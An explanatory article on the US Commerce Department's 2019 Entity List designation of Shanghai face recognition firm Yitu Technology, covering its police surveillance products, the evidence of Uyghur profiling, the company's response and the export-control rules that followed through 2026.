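# Yitu Technology's 2019 addition to the US Entity List

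## What was Yitu in 2019, and what is the Entity List?

Yitu Technology is an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai, best known for its facial recognition software. On October 9, 2019, the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom no one may supply controlled items without a license. The department added seven other Chinese technology companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang, a region in northwest China, the same day. US officials said all 28 were involved in human rights abuses against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in the region.

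### The company and its customers

Leo Zhu (Zhu Long in Chinese order) and Lin Chenxi founded Yitu in 2012. Zhu, the chief executive, had a doctorate in statistics from the University of California, Los Angeles, and had done postdoctoral work at MIT. Lin ran product research and development. Yitu's backers eventually included the venture investors Sequoia Capital and Hillhouse Capital and the state-owned Industrial and Commercial Bank of China. In August 2019, weeks before the US added Yitu to the Entity List, the Chinese government named the company to its "national team" of AI companies.

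Most of the early demand came from the police, according to Lin in Li's *Chinese facial recognition start-up eyes global opportunities beyond public security*. Lin also described finance and medicine as existing uses, and he hoped to sell to governments in Africa and Europe. Banks used Yitu's software to check the identity of people at cash machines. City governments bought "smart city" systems, and hospitals bought medical AI, a line that Yitu later gave up, according to the digest published with Du and Yu's *Why China’s Four Dragons of AI Vision in Vertical Fields Have Fallen* (2025). Outside China, Yitu sold to the Malaysian police and had opened offices in London and Singapore, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu wins Shanghai government contract and considers IPO on city’s new exchange*.

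Yitu said in its 2020 prospectus that it had supplied more than 800 clients in China, according to Wu in *US-blacklisted AI company Yitu files for Shanghai IPO*. But its five largest clients, all linked to the state, brought in 62% of its 2020 revenue, according to Lau (2021) in *SenseTime’s Hong Kong IPO could be a boon*, who also named the Shanghai government as a key client.

### What Dragonfly Eye does

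Dragonfly Eye is the system that Yitu sold to police. An officer can use it to try to identify an unknown person from a picture, such as a still from a street camera. Face search systems generally use a neural network (a program trained on very many images of faces) to turn the picture into a string of numbers that describes the face. The computer compares this string with the ones already calculated for every photograph in a database, and returns the closest matches with the identities on file. Checking a bank customer's identity at a cash machine is easier because the customer has already claimed to be a particular person, so the software makes only one comparison.

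The photographs belonged to the government. Daily Sabah (2017) described the source as China's national database of 1.3 billion people, plus 500 million who had entered the country in recent years. That adds up to the 1.8 billion faces that press profiles of Yitu often mention. The claims about search speed come from Yitu's founders. Lin told Li that searching 1.4 billion faces took three seconds, and Zhu claimed in an interview with Aldama, in *China’s big brother*, that Yitu's machines could pick a person out of at least 2 billion within seconds.

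Police can also use the system to find where a known person is now. Zhu demonstrated this on stage at a 2017 conference held by the telecommunications company Huawei. He gave the system an identity photograph of a Huawei executive, and within seconds it found the man on cameras in the convention hall, according to Lifehacker, whose writer attended as Huawei's guest. The staged demonstration covered only one building, but a search of Shanghai would follow the same steps on a much larger scale.

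At Gongbei Port, the crossing between Zhuhai and Macau, fewer than a dozen customs officers faced 400,000 travelers a day, Li wrote. Cameras photographed every traveler, and the system matched each face against national databases. It then flagged anyone who crossed back and forth several times in a day, as smugglers tend to do. The system had to identify everyone, including people not already under suspicion, to find the few whose movements looked odd.

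By 2017, more than 20 provincial security departments and more than 150 municipal systems used Dragonfly Eye, and in its first three months on the Shanghai metro it led to the capture of 567 suspects, according to Biometric Update's *Yitu Technologies’ AI powers massive facial recognition capabilities*. The number of captures does not show how many people the system misidentified. If software mistook one stranger in a million for the person sought, a search of 1.8 billion photographs would still return about 1,800 wrong people.

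Yitu competed on accuracy, and there was outside evidence that its software was accurate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a laboratory within the US Commerce Department, regularly tests face recognition software from around the world. In November 2018 two Yitu algorithms took first and second place, the third time in a row that the company had come top, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018). Less than a year later, another part of the Commerce Department put Yitu on the Entity List.

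### The four dragons

Journalists usually grouped Yitu with SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, calling the four companies the "AI dragons", "four little dragons" or "AI quartet". They were rivals with no formal ties, but all four used technology for recognizing faces in very large collections of images and depended on Chinese government customers. Bao (2020) reported in *Facial Recognition Firm Yitu Steps Closer to STAR Market Listing* that together they held 60% of China's $1.46 billion machine vision market in 2019. SenseTime was the largest. All four spent heavily on research, and none was profitable when Lau wrote about them in 2021.

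The grouping is convenient but can mislead. Much more is on record about SenseTime than about Yitu, so it's easy to assume that what is true of SenseTime is also true of Yitu. The US government also didn't list all four companies at once. It added three of them to the Entity List in October 2019 and CloudWalk in May 2020.

### What the Entity List is

The Entity List began as a tool against the spread of weapons. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology, require exporters to take care that their products do not end up in foreign weapons programs. But exporters often can't tell what a foreign buyer is doing, so in February 1997 the Commerce Department started publishing names. *BXA Facts Entities* (1997), a press notice from the Bureau of Export Administration, which then ran export controls, described the first of them as end users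 involved in developing weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to carry them. Anyone who wanted to sell to them now needed a license.

The grounds for listing later widened to include activities that the State Department has sanctioned and activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to the *Entity List* page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls today. BIS added Yitu on the second ground, which dates from a rule proposed in June 2007 and brought into force in August 2008 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2008). A month later, BIS added 24 Iranian entities on the same ground (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

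The phrase "foreign policy interests" is broad, and the list grew. It had about 200 names in its first decade, about 700 by early 2017 and almost 1,400 by late 2020. The US added Huawei in May 2019.

The End-User Review Committee decides who is added to the Entity List and who is removed. Its members come from the Departments of Commerce (which chairs it), State, Defense and Energy, and from the Treasury where appropriate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the rule that listed Yitu, sets out the committee's standard and voting rules. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than proof in court. The committee can add a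 party by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry.

Three departments can list a company such as Yitu over the objection of the fourth, and any one department can then block its removal, even if the other three want it removed. BIS does not have to warn the company before listing it, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments. A company may therefore first learn of its listing when the public does.

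### A license requirement, not a freeze

The Entity List requires suppliers to get a license from BIS before sending a listed company any item subject to the EAR, meaning any good, software or technology covered by US export rules. News reports often call the list a blacklist, which suggests a broader restriction. The license requirement also applies to suppliers outside the United States, because the rules apply to covered items wherever they are, including some made abroad. BIS can grant or refuse a license, but for nearly everything Yitu might want, it announced a presumption of denial, a policy of refusing unless the applicant gives a strong reason to grant the license.

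Yitu kept its bank accounts after it was added to the Entity List, and Americans could still buy from it. If the US Treasury had frozen its assets instead, Yitu would have lost access to its property within American reach, and Americans would have had to stop almost all dealings with it. Wu's report on the 2020 share offering incorrectly describes Yitu as barred from doing business in the United States since 2018. The listing came in 2019 and did not impose such a ban.

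### The rule of October 2019

BIS filed the rule on the afternoon of October 7, 2019, and it took effect on publication two days later. Of its 28 names, 20 belonged to the Xinjiang police: the public security bureau of the regional government, 18 bureaus under it in cities and prefectures and in the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies. (Lau's article turns all 28 into technology companies, an easy slip to make.)

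*U.S. expands blacklist to include China's top AI startups* (Shepardson and Horwitz, 2019) is the main source for what the companies sold, and *Mapping more of China's tech giants* (Cave, Ryan and Xu) adds some detail on iFlytek and Meiya Pico. The last column shows which companies BIS listed with an address in Xinjiang.

| Company | What it sold | Xinjiang address in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | Video surveillance equipment | Urumqi |
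| Dahua Technology | Video surveillance equipment | Urumqi |
| iFlytek | Speech recognition | None |
| Megvii Technology | Face recognition | None |
| SenseTime | Face recognition and other image analysis | None |
| Xiamen Meiya Pico | Digital forensics and data recovery | Urumqi and Kashgar |
| Yitu Technologies | Face recognition | None |
| Yixin Science and Technology | No clear public description | Urumqi |

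Yixin is the least known of the companies added with Yitu. BIS listed four other names for it, including Ecguard, and offices in Urumqi and Beijing. Shepardson and Horwitz named it but did not clearly explain what it does.

For Yitu, BIS gave one address, on the 23rd floor of an office building in Shanghai's Changning district. Like Yitu, the three other companies listed without a Xinjiang address worked mainly in software, which a company can supply from anywhere, so the missing address is weak evidence for or against Yitu's involvement in Xinjiang.

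The timing drew suspicion because American and Chinese negotiators were due to meet in Washington that week, 15 months into a trade war. Shepardson and Horwitz noted that the measure followed the pattern already used against Huawei. US officials denied any connection with the talks. The State Department also placed visa restrictions on Chinese officials it believed were involved in the abuses, which fits the official explanation but hardly rules out a second motive.

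The law firm Baker McKenzie (2019) wrote that this "appear[s]" to be the first time the United States had used the list against companies accused of human rights violations "not otherwise involving items subject to the EAR". The firm saw the listing as new because it rested on the abuses themselves, with no need to show that an American product had been diverted. There may have been an earlier case in which a company had, for example, shipped controlled American equipment to a government that used it for repression.

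The history of the list makes this plausible. Its first targets were weapons programs, and Washington added Huawei, the best-known Chinese company listed before October 2019, for what it called national security reasons. But a first is hard to confirm without checking the many hundreds of earlier entries, and Baker McKenzie cited no such search. The narrow version of the claim is probably right, but the firm did not make the broader claim that human rights had never before figured in a listing.

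## Why was Yitu listed, and how did it respond?

The US government listed Yitu for helping the Chinese authorities repress Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, but it did not publish the facts behind that finding. The public evidence, mainly reporting on cities outside Xinjiang, links Yitu to software that picks out Uyghur faces. Yitu objected to the listing, but the parts of its statement that reporters quoted did not mention Uyghurs or Xinjiang.

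### The finding

*China's System of Oppression in Xinjiang* (Millward and Peterson, 2020) reports that Xinjiang's authorities have interned more than a million people since 2017. Police there use face recognition cameras and phone inspections, and they have collected DNA, voice prints and face scans from residents. They feed this data into a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people whose behavior it scores as suspicious. It can flag people for having more than two children or avoiding the front door. In one week of June 2017, the system flagged 24,421 people in four districts, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to camps.

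In its October 2019 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that, in this campaign, the 20 police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the eight companies were "enabling" such activities. It also wrote that all 28 "have been implicated in human rights violations and abuses". The distinction made no practical difference because BIS applied the same license requirement and presumption of denial to both groups.

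"Enabling" could mean, for example, that a company wrote software for the Xinjiang police, sold them equipment through a contractor, or developed a tool elsewhere in China that they later adopted. BIS did not say which of these Yitu had done, and it published no product, contract, customer or date for any of the eight companies.

The End-User Review Committee needed "specific and articulable facts" to list Yitu, so a general suspicion of Chinese AI companies would not have been enough. The word "implicated" suggests that the committee considered past conduct and not only future risk. Outsiders can't check whether the facts were sound, or whether they came from intelligence reports or newspapers.

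BIS also did not explain why it chose these eight companies. According to Millward and Peterson, more than 1,400 Chinese companies supplied Xinjiang's surveillance industry, and the US had listed only a handful of them by September 2020. They proposed a public repository of rights abuses to inform future listings. The repository would also have let outsiders see some of the evidence.

### What the addresses can show

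BIS gave almost no details about individual companies beyond the addresses in the rule. The rule lists Xinjiang addresses for four of the eight companies, and Yitu is not one of the four.

In *Chinese Firms Use U.S. Tech in Xinjiang Surveillance*, Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, traced a majority-owned Hikvision subsidiary to the same offices as the police in Yutian, Xinjiang. The subsidiary had published the winning bids for "smart city" projects there.

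But the lack of an address is much weaker evidence, because BIS gave no Xinjiang address for iFlytek, SenseTime or Megvii either, and all three had done business in the region, according to *China's leading AI start-ups hit by U.S. blacklisting* (2019), a Financial Times story carried by the Los Angeles Times. In 2016 iFlytek won a bid to supply police in Kashgar with 25 sets of equipment for collecting voice patterns. SenseTime had recently sold its majority stake in a police surveillance company in Xinjiang, and Megvii acknowledged earning some revenue there. The story reported no contract, subsidiary or revenue in Xinjiang for Yitu.

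### Public evidence about Yitu

The most important public allegation came on April 14, 2019, six months before the listing, when the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using face recognition to look for Uyghurs by their appearance and record their movements. According to ABS-CBN's article *China's blacklisted AI firms*, the Times named Yitu, Megvii and SenseTime among the companies behind the software.

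Software that classifies faces by ethnicity sorts everyone who passes the camera, unlike a Dragonfly Eye search for a particular person. Police can use it to track Uyghurs as a group without suspecting any of them of a crime. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that one city in central China ran 500,000 such checks in a month, and that police in the wealthy eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou also used the technology.

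The Times report is evidence of ethnic classification outside Xinjiang. The summaries attribute the software to several companies together, so they do not establish which cities used Yitu's. The official finding, however, concerned a campaign against Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. One could argue that tracking Uyghurs in Hangzhou extends that campaign to people who have left the region, and that software written for one city's police is easy to supply to another's. BIS may have reasoned this way, or it may have had evidence from Xinjiang.

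The US government made no specific public claim about Yitu until December 2021, when the Treasury restricted American investment in its parent company. The Treasury wrote in *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* that Yitu had been involved in developing face recognition technology that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs". It added that the technology had become part of China's growing camera networks, and that Yitu had opened an overseas office to sell to foreign police.

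Treasury officials may have relied on the Times article rather than confirming it independently, which would leave only one underlying source. The Treasury's wording is very close to Hong Kong Free Press's description of the article, down to the phrase about looking "exclusively" for Uyghurs.

The Treasury was also more specific about other companies. It wrote that the drone maker DJI had supplied the Xinjiang police, and that in 2018 residents of Xinjiang had to download surveillance software made by Meiya Pico. It tied five of the eight companies to Xinjiang in this way. For the other three, the face recognition companies Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk, it described software aimed at Uyghurs or other minorities but did not say the software was used in Xinjiang. If officials had publishable evidence of a Yitu project there, this would have been an obvious place to include it.

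In November 2019, a month after the listing, Cave and colleagues added Yitu to a public database of Chinese technology companies run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra. They also introduced summaries of companies' activities in Xinjiang. They wrote that police had long used the surveillance technologies of "most of these companies" on Chinese citizens, especially Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. Yitu could well be one of those companies, but the word "most" leaves this uncertain. In their executive summary, they reported new evidence of work in Xinjiang by ByteDance and Huawei but mentioned none for Yitu.

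Some companies appear in procurement records, which are much stronger evidence because they can identify the buyer, the place and the equipment. In 2017, Dahua and a local firm, Leon Technology, won a $61 million surveillance project in Xinjiang's Qiemo County, according to *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance*, an investigation by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM. The tender called for police stations, data centers and checkpoints. Coverage of Yitu's listing includes no comparable record for Yitu. This doesn't rule out sales to Xinjiang, since a contractor can win a tender under its own name and buy the software from another company.

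Yitu's sales to Chinese police in general are well documented. By 2017, more than 20 of mainland China's 31 provincial security departments used Dragonfly Eye. Xinjiang's may have been among them, but the number does not show that it was.

A presentation on the surveillance of Uyghurs, posted on the New Mexico Legislature's website, comes closest to placing Yitu's products in Xinjiang. It lists Yitu among five companies whose software detects Uyghur and Kazakh faces in video. But the slide cites no source for this, and the presenter may have been repeating the Times report or the US listing.

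### Yitu's statement

Yitu published its reply in Chinese on the messaging app WeChat, according to *3 of China’s Leading A.I. Firms Land on U.S.’s Latest Blacklist* (Elegant, 2019). The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech champions denounce US blacklisting as foreign ministry says ‘stay tuned’* has the longest English quotation from the reply. Yitu said it was "strongly opposed" to the decision and that since its founding it had aimed to build "a safer, healthier and more convenient world". It also described innovation as a way to "empower all mankind".

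Caixin Global's *Chinese Companies Protest Inclusion in U.S. Export Blacklist* (2019) reported that Yitu would "remain in communication with the U.S. government". TechNode reported that Yitu, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision had all said they complied with Chinese law. Yitu declined to comment to the Financial Times.

In the passages that reporters quoted, Yitu neither denied making software that detects Uyghurs nor said whether it had customers in Xinjiang. Its point about Chinese law also fails to answer the accusation, because a company could obey the law and still enable the abuses the US government described. Millward and Peterson explain that since 2015 China had passed a series of vaguely worded laws and regulations that gave the authorities new justifications for detaining Muslims.

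Ma and Wang (2019) wrote in *Blacklisting of Chinese tech companies slammed*, an article in the state-run China Daily, that all eight companies had objected to the lack of factual evidence. That would have been a fair complaint from Yitu, given how little BIS published. But Ma and Wang quoted no one from Yitu, and three of the eight companies had not immediately answered the South China Morning Post's requests for comment, so "all eight" may be a generalization.

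Megvii gave a much fuller defense. It told Elegant that there were "no grounds" for its listing, that projects in Xinjiang brought in about 1% of its revenue in 2018, and that it earned nothing there in the first half of 2019. It also said it required clients not to weaponize its technology, according to Shepardson and Horwitz. Megvii had already rebutted one accusation. In June 2019, Human Rights Watch withdrew an allegation that an app for tracking Uyghurs used Megvii's technology, the Los Angeles Times reported.

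Megvii also had more reason to give figures, because it had applied in August to sell shares in Hong Kong and needed to reassure investors. Yitu had not yet filed for a share sale and had published no accounts, so outsiders could not have checked a similar claim about its revenue.

SenseTime took a different tone in each language. In English, SenseTime (2019) said it was "deeply disappointed", promised to work with the authorities to resolve the situation, and mentioned that it was developing a code of ethics for AI. In Chinese, it "strongly" opposed the decision and called on the US government to re-examine it (Lai and Lv, 2019, *Hikvision, iFlytek and Other Sanctioned Chinese Firms Protest US Trade Ban*). Yitu's statement is available in English mostly as short translated quotations, so one shouldn't read too much into its tone.

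### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Geng Shuang said that Xinjiang had no human rights problem of the kind the US described, and that Washington was using the accusation to interfere in China's affairs. CGTN's *China refutes U.S. entities blacklist over so-called abuse in Xinjiang* (2019) reports that he described the camps as vocational training centers meant to counter terrorism and extremism. The commerce ministry asked the US to remove all 28 names from the list. Because Beijing denied any abuses, it had no need to discuss Yitu's own conduct.

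Chinese state media also questioned the motive. The news agency Xinhua described the aim as "hindering China's development", TechNode reported. This claim has some merit, because the US had just restricted several of China's most promising AI companies, including Yitu, which Beijing had named to its "national team" only weeks earlier. But the US also listed 20 police bodies and an obscure company, Yixin, which it would hardly have needed to do if its aim were to slow down Chinese AI.

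US officials denied any link between the listing and that week's trade talks. Lu Xiang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the South China Morning Post that the listing was "very unfriendly", but he also treated Xinjiang as separate from trade and said the Chinese delegation would not discuss it. Yitu was still on the Entity List in December 2021, under a new president. Washington had therefore not removed it in exchange for trade concessions, which gives the US denial some support.

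The US rights group Freedom House applauded the decision and urged the government to list more surveillance companies. Senator Ted Cruz, part of a bipartisan group of senators pushing for sanctions over Xinjiang, called the decision an "excellent step forward".

Some supporters wanted stronger measures. Human Rights Watch and members of Congress had asked for sanctions under the Global Magnitsky Act, which allows the US to freeze the assets of human rights abusers. Julian Ku, a law professor at Hofstra University, wrote that the listing was milder than those sanctions but was the first concrete action any government had taken against China over Xinjiang. Wang reports in *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist* that the Commerce Department later confirmed "protecting human rights worldwide" as a criterion for the Entity List. In 2019 the department had relied on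 the broader phrase "foreign policy interests".

### Asking for removal

A listed company can ask for its entry to be removed or changed by writing to the chair of the End-User Review Committee with its reasons. The committee must approve the request unanimously, and the company cannot challenge a refusal through BIS's ordinary appeals process.

Yitu would have had trouble writing a persuasive request for removal because BIS had not published the facts the company needed to rebut. TechNode mentioned that the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE had come off the US blacklist, but ZTE knew what it had to put right because it had violated US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Yitu could have disclosed its sales in Xinjiang or promised to stop classifying faces by ethnicity, but it would not have known whether either step addressed the committee's concerns.

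Other companies were more open about their plans. iFlytek said it would appeal to the relevant US departments, Lai and Lv reported. SenseTime later tried to narrow its listing instead. Its prospectus for a Hong Kong share sale cited a law firm's opinion that the restrictions covered only one subsidiary, Beijing SenseTime, according to Bloomberg's *Blacklisted China AI Firm Says Just One Unit Subject to Sanction*.

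There is no known public record of Yitu requesting removal. Its promise to stay in communication with the US government might have meant a formal request, informal talks or very little. BIS announces removals but does not publish the requests it receives, so Yitu could have applied unsuccessfully without outsiders knowing.

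## What did the listing prohibit, and what did it leave legal?

The October 2019 listing restricted what suppliers could send Yitu, but Yitu could still sell to Americans, accept their investment, download open-source software and probably have its chips made abroad. Later US measures limited several of these activities. The most important, in October 2022, extended the controls on Yitu to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

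### Yitu's entry, clause by clause

In Yitu's entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license "for all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Export controls normally depend on the product. An ordinary commercial product that is not on the Commerce Control List, such as an American office chair, is labeled EAR99 and can usually go to China without a license. Yitu's listing required a license even for EAR99 goods, according to the law firm Covington's note to clients, *U.S. Department of Commerce Adds 28 Chinese Entities to the Entity List* (2019).

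The license requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers such as a resale inside China. It applies whenever Yitu is the purchaser, the intermediate consignee (who receives goods on their way to someone else), the ultimate consignee (the final recipient) or the end user. Yitu could not avoid it by ordering American servers for delivery straight to a client, because Yitu would still be the purchaser. But if a hospital bought the servers itself and ran Yitu's software on them, Yitu would arguably have none of these roles.

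The EAR also contain license exceptions, which let suppliers ship certain goods, such as replacements for faulty parts, without applying for a license. BIS made none of them available for Yitu, so a supplier that had legally sold Yitu an American server in September 2019 needed a license to send a spare part for it in November.

BIS agreed to judge applications case by case, rather than presume denial, for items under eight Commerce Control List codes: 1A004.c, 1A004.d, 1A995, 1A999.a, 1D003, 2A983, 2D983 and 2E983. These cover equipment that detects explosives or chemical, biological and radiation hazards, some protective gear, and related software and technology. The same policy applied to medical and consumer goods that protect against chemical or biological agents. Hogan Lovells' *BIS targets alleged human rights violations by expanding Entity List* (2019) gives surgical masks, latex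 gloves and disinfectant soap as examples. BIS did not explain its choice, but these goods mostly keep people safe and were of little use to a company that made face recognition software.

In July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added items "necessary to detect, identify and treat infectious disease" to the case-by-case category. The change applied to all 37 entries from October 2019 and June 2020, including Yitu's. It may have helped Yitu, which was selling medical AI to hospitals. A supplier could have argued that a computer for analyzing lung scans qualified, though BIS could have refused.

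The 2019 rule also had a savings clause for goods already in transit. A shipment could go ahead under the old rules if, on October 9, 2019, it was aboard a carrier on its way to a port of export or reexport to fill an actual order. Goods still in a warehouse that day did not qualify, even if Yitu had ordered or paid for them. The clause did not cover in-country transfers, so a Chinese reseller with American goods on a truck to Yitu's office could not rely on it. BIS gave suppliers no further time to complete existing contracts.

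### Six transactions under the 2019 rule

Suppose a US distributor sold Yitu a graphics processor, the type of chip most widely used to train AI. Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, so a processor shipped from there was covered even if it was made in Taiwan. Before the listing, the distributor could normally have shipped it to China without a license. Afterward, the distributor needed a license and would probably not get one. If the distributor instead shipped the processor to China directly from the Taiwanese factory, the EAR applied only if the processor met one of the tests for foreign-made goods.

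A Chinese reseller also needed a license to pass on an American-made server to Yitu. American-made goods remain subject to the EAR wherever they are, so the license requirement covered even an in-country transfer between two companies in China. US officials might have found it hard to punish a reseller that ignored the rule. But BIS can also list those who act on behalf of a listed company, which would threaten the reseller's own American supplies.

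If a Chinese factory had assembled the server around American chips, the server counted as foreign-made, so the de minimis rule applied. Under this rule, a foreign-made product is generally subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25% of its value. Covington defines controlled content as content that would need a license if sent separately to the product's destination country.

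The same test applied when a foreign foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, made a chip for Yitu. For example, if the foundry mounted the chip on a $400 circuit board that included $120 of controlled American parts, those parts would make up 30% of the board's value, and the foundry would need a license to send it to Yitu. With $80 of such parts, or 20%, the board would fall below the threshold.

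Covington's definition depends on the destination country, not the buyer. On that reading, American parts that exporters could ship to most Chinese customers without a license did not count toward the 25%, even though Yitu could not buy the same parts separately. A few kinds of American content count in any amount, including certain military and satellite parts in goods bound for China, but a commercial AI chip was unlikely to contain them.

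A bare chip was even less likely to reach 25%, because much of the American contribution to chipmaking is design software and factory machines, which do not end up inside the chip. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by covering items based on how they were made. In 2019, however, the general version of the rule applied only if both the item and the American technology behind it were under national security controls, and most commercial chips were not.

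A foundry could probably have made a chip for Yitu without a US license. Yitu would have had more trouble designing its next chip, because American suppliers needed a license to send it new chip design software or unpublished technical data.

Yitu could also download published open-source software. The EAR generally do not cover software that is freely available to the public, although publishers of encryption code sometimes had to notify BIS first. Yitu could therefore keep using PyTorch and TensorFlow, the free machine learning tools from Facebook and Google. This was a large gap in the restrictions because Yitu was a software company. But American companies needed a license to send Yitu unpublished code.

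An American company could legally buy from Yitu, because the license requirement covered goods, software and technology sent to Yitu, not payments. The requirement could still apply after the purchase. A Yitu device became subject to the EAR once it was in the United States, so an American customer who sent a faulty one back to Shanghai for repair would have been exporting it to Yitu.

A US fund could also invest in Yitu, because the Entity List does not regulate transfers of money, but it could not supply Yitu with American servers or unpublished technology along with the investment without a license.

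### Subsidiaries with other names

The listing did not automatically cover Yitu's subsidiaries, parent or sister companies. Both law firms explained that the license requirement did not extend to a related company that was legally distinct and not acting as a front for the listed one. A supplier still needed a license to sell to a Yitu subsidiary if it knew the goods would end up with the listed company. Hogan Lovells advised suppliers to check who owned their Chinese customers before selling to them.

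It is hard to tell which Yitu companies the listing covered. BIS named "Yitu Technologies", with one Shanghai address and no aliases, which looks more like a brand name than a registered company name. Other US agencies have used fuller names. The Treasury named the parent, Yitu Limited, and Shanghai Yitu Technology Co., Ltd., which the parent owns or controls, while the Pentagon named Shanghai Yitu Network Technology Co., Ltd. A cautious supplier would probably have treated all of them as listed.

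BIS made the name in SenseTime's entry more precise but never did the same for Yitu's. It first listed SenseTime as "Sense Time", but by July 2020 the entry named Beijing Sensetime Technology Development Co., Ltd. That gave SenseTime a basis for its later argument that the restrictions covered only one subsidiary.

### The investment ban of December 2021

In December 2021 the U.S. Treasury barred Americans from buying or selling Yitu Limited's publicly traded securities, derivatives of them, and funds or other securities designed to provide exposure to them. It acted under a presidential order on companies in China's military and surveillance sectors. The Treasury did not freeze Yitu's assets or stop Americans from doing other business with the company.

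Yitu had no publicly traded shares, so the ban had little direct effect at the time. A US fund could still buy a private stake, but one would have been less attractive because investors in young companies often hope to sell their shares after a stock market listing.

The Treasury has since restricted private deals too. Its outbound investment rule, in force since January 2, 2025, bars Americans from many kinds of investment in Chinese companies that develop AI for mass surveillance. The rule is also stricter for AI companies on the Entity List. Whether it bans a particular investment in Yitu depends on the terms of the deal and on what the company is developing.

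### Footnote 4 and foreign-made chips

The listing itself changed most in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) used its chip export rule to add a "footnote 4" to the entries of 28 Chinese organizations, including Yitu. From October 21, 2022, the footnote applied a much broader foreign direct product rule to them.

Under footnote 4, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it passes two tests. It passes the first if it is the direct product of American software or technology under any of 18 codes, which cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security. It also passes if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is a direct product of such software or technology. It passes the second test if the supplier knows that Yitu is a party to the transaction, or that the item will go into equipment that Yitu makes,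 buys or orders.

With this change, the foreign foundry, which probably needed no license before, now needs one to make Yitu's chip if it relies on the covered technology or equipment, as advanced foundries generally do. This is true even if the chip contains no American parts. The 25% threshold does not exempt the chip, because an item that meets the foreign direct product rule is subject to the EAR regardless of its US content. Footnote 4 also has no minimum performance level, so it can cover ordinary memory chips as well as AI processors.

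The footnote 4 rule that applies to Yitu is similar to one the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already applied to Huawei, according to EMSNow's *Pillsbury Law Group Analysis of Recent U.S. Commerce China-Related Export Controls*. The regulatory text lists the same codes for both rules, except that footnote 4 adds two for information security. Yitu had been on the Entity List for three years before it faced restrictions close to Huawei's.

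BIS said it needed the broader rule because many supercomputer parts based on US technology are made outside the United States. It tied 16 of the 28 organizations to supercomputing, nuclear or military work, but gave no separate reason for choosing Yitu. The closest it came was probably its statement that China was using AI surveillance tools "without regard for basic human rights". Five of the eight companies listed in October 2019 (Yitu, SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Dahua) received the footnote, but Hikvision did not.

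The same rule introduced controls on advanced AI chips for all of China, with a presumption of denial for most license applications. After that, removal from the Entity List would not by itself have given Yitu unrestricted access to the most powerful American chips.

### The Pentagon's list

In January 2024 the Pentagon added Yitu Network Technology to its list of Chinese military companies, Ali, Alper and Martina reported. The company appears in the Department of Defense (2024) notice as Shanghai Yitu Network Technology Co., Ltd. It has stayed on the list since then, including in the June 2026 edition.

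The Pentagon's grounds for designating Yitu differ from those for the Entity List. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) describes Yitu as indirectly owned by the Chinese government body that oversees state-owned companies, and as indirectly affiliated with that body, the industry ministry, the defense industry regulator and the People's Liberation Army. The notice does not mention Uyghurs or Xinjiang. It gives no ownership percentage and names no military project, so outsiders can't judge how close these ties are. Yitu may ask the Pentagon to reconsider, and here it at least knows which claims it would have to rebut.

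The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies does not impose immediate sanctions, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*. But since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not sign or renew contracts with listed companies. From June 30, 2027, it also may not buy their goods and services indirectly, so the law firm Crowell & Moring has advised contractors to check their supply chains. An American company can still buy from Yitu, but it may have to keep Yitu's products out of what it sells to the Pentagon.

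### The suspended rule on affiliates

In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending the license requirement to any foreign company owned 50% or more by one or more listed companies. If Yitu Technologies owned 60% of a medical software company, for example, suppliers would have to treat that company as listed. The rule would not cover Yitu's parent merely because the parent owned a listed company.

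The rule applied for only about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the US and China. As of early December 2026, suppliers still do not need to include a legally distinct Yitu subsidiary on their lists of restricted customers just because Yitu owns it. That will change in January unless BIS extends the suspension again.

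### Remote use of advanced chips

The 2019 rule generally left Yitu free to rent computing power from a data center outside China, because the chips never reached Yitu. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals for Chinese companies in general. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing controls.

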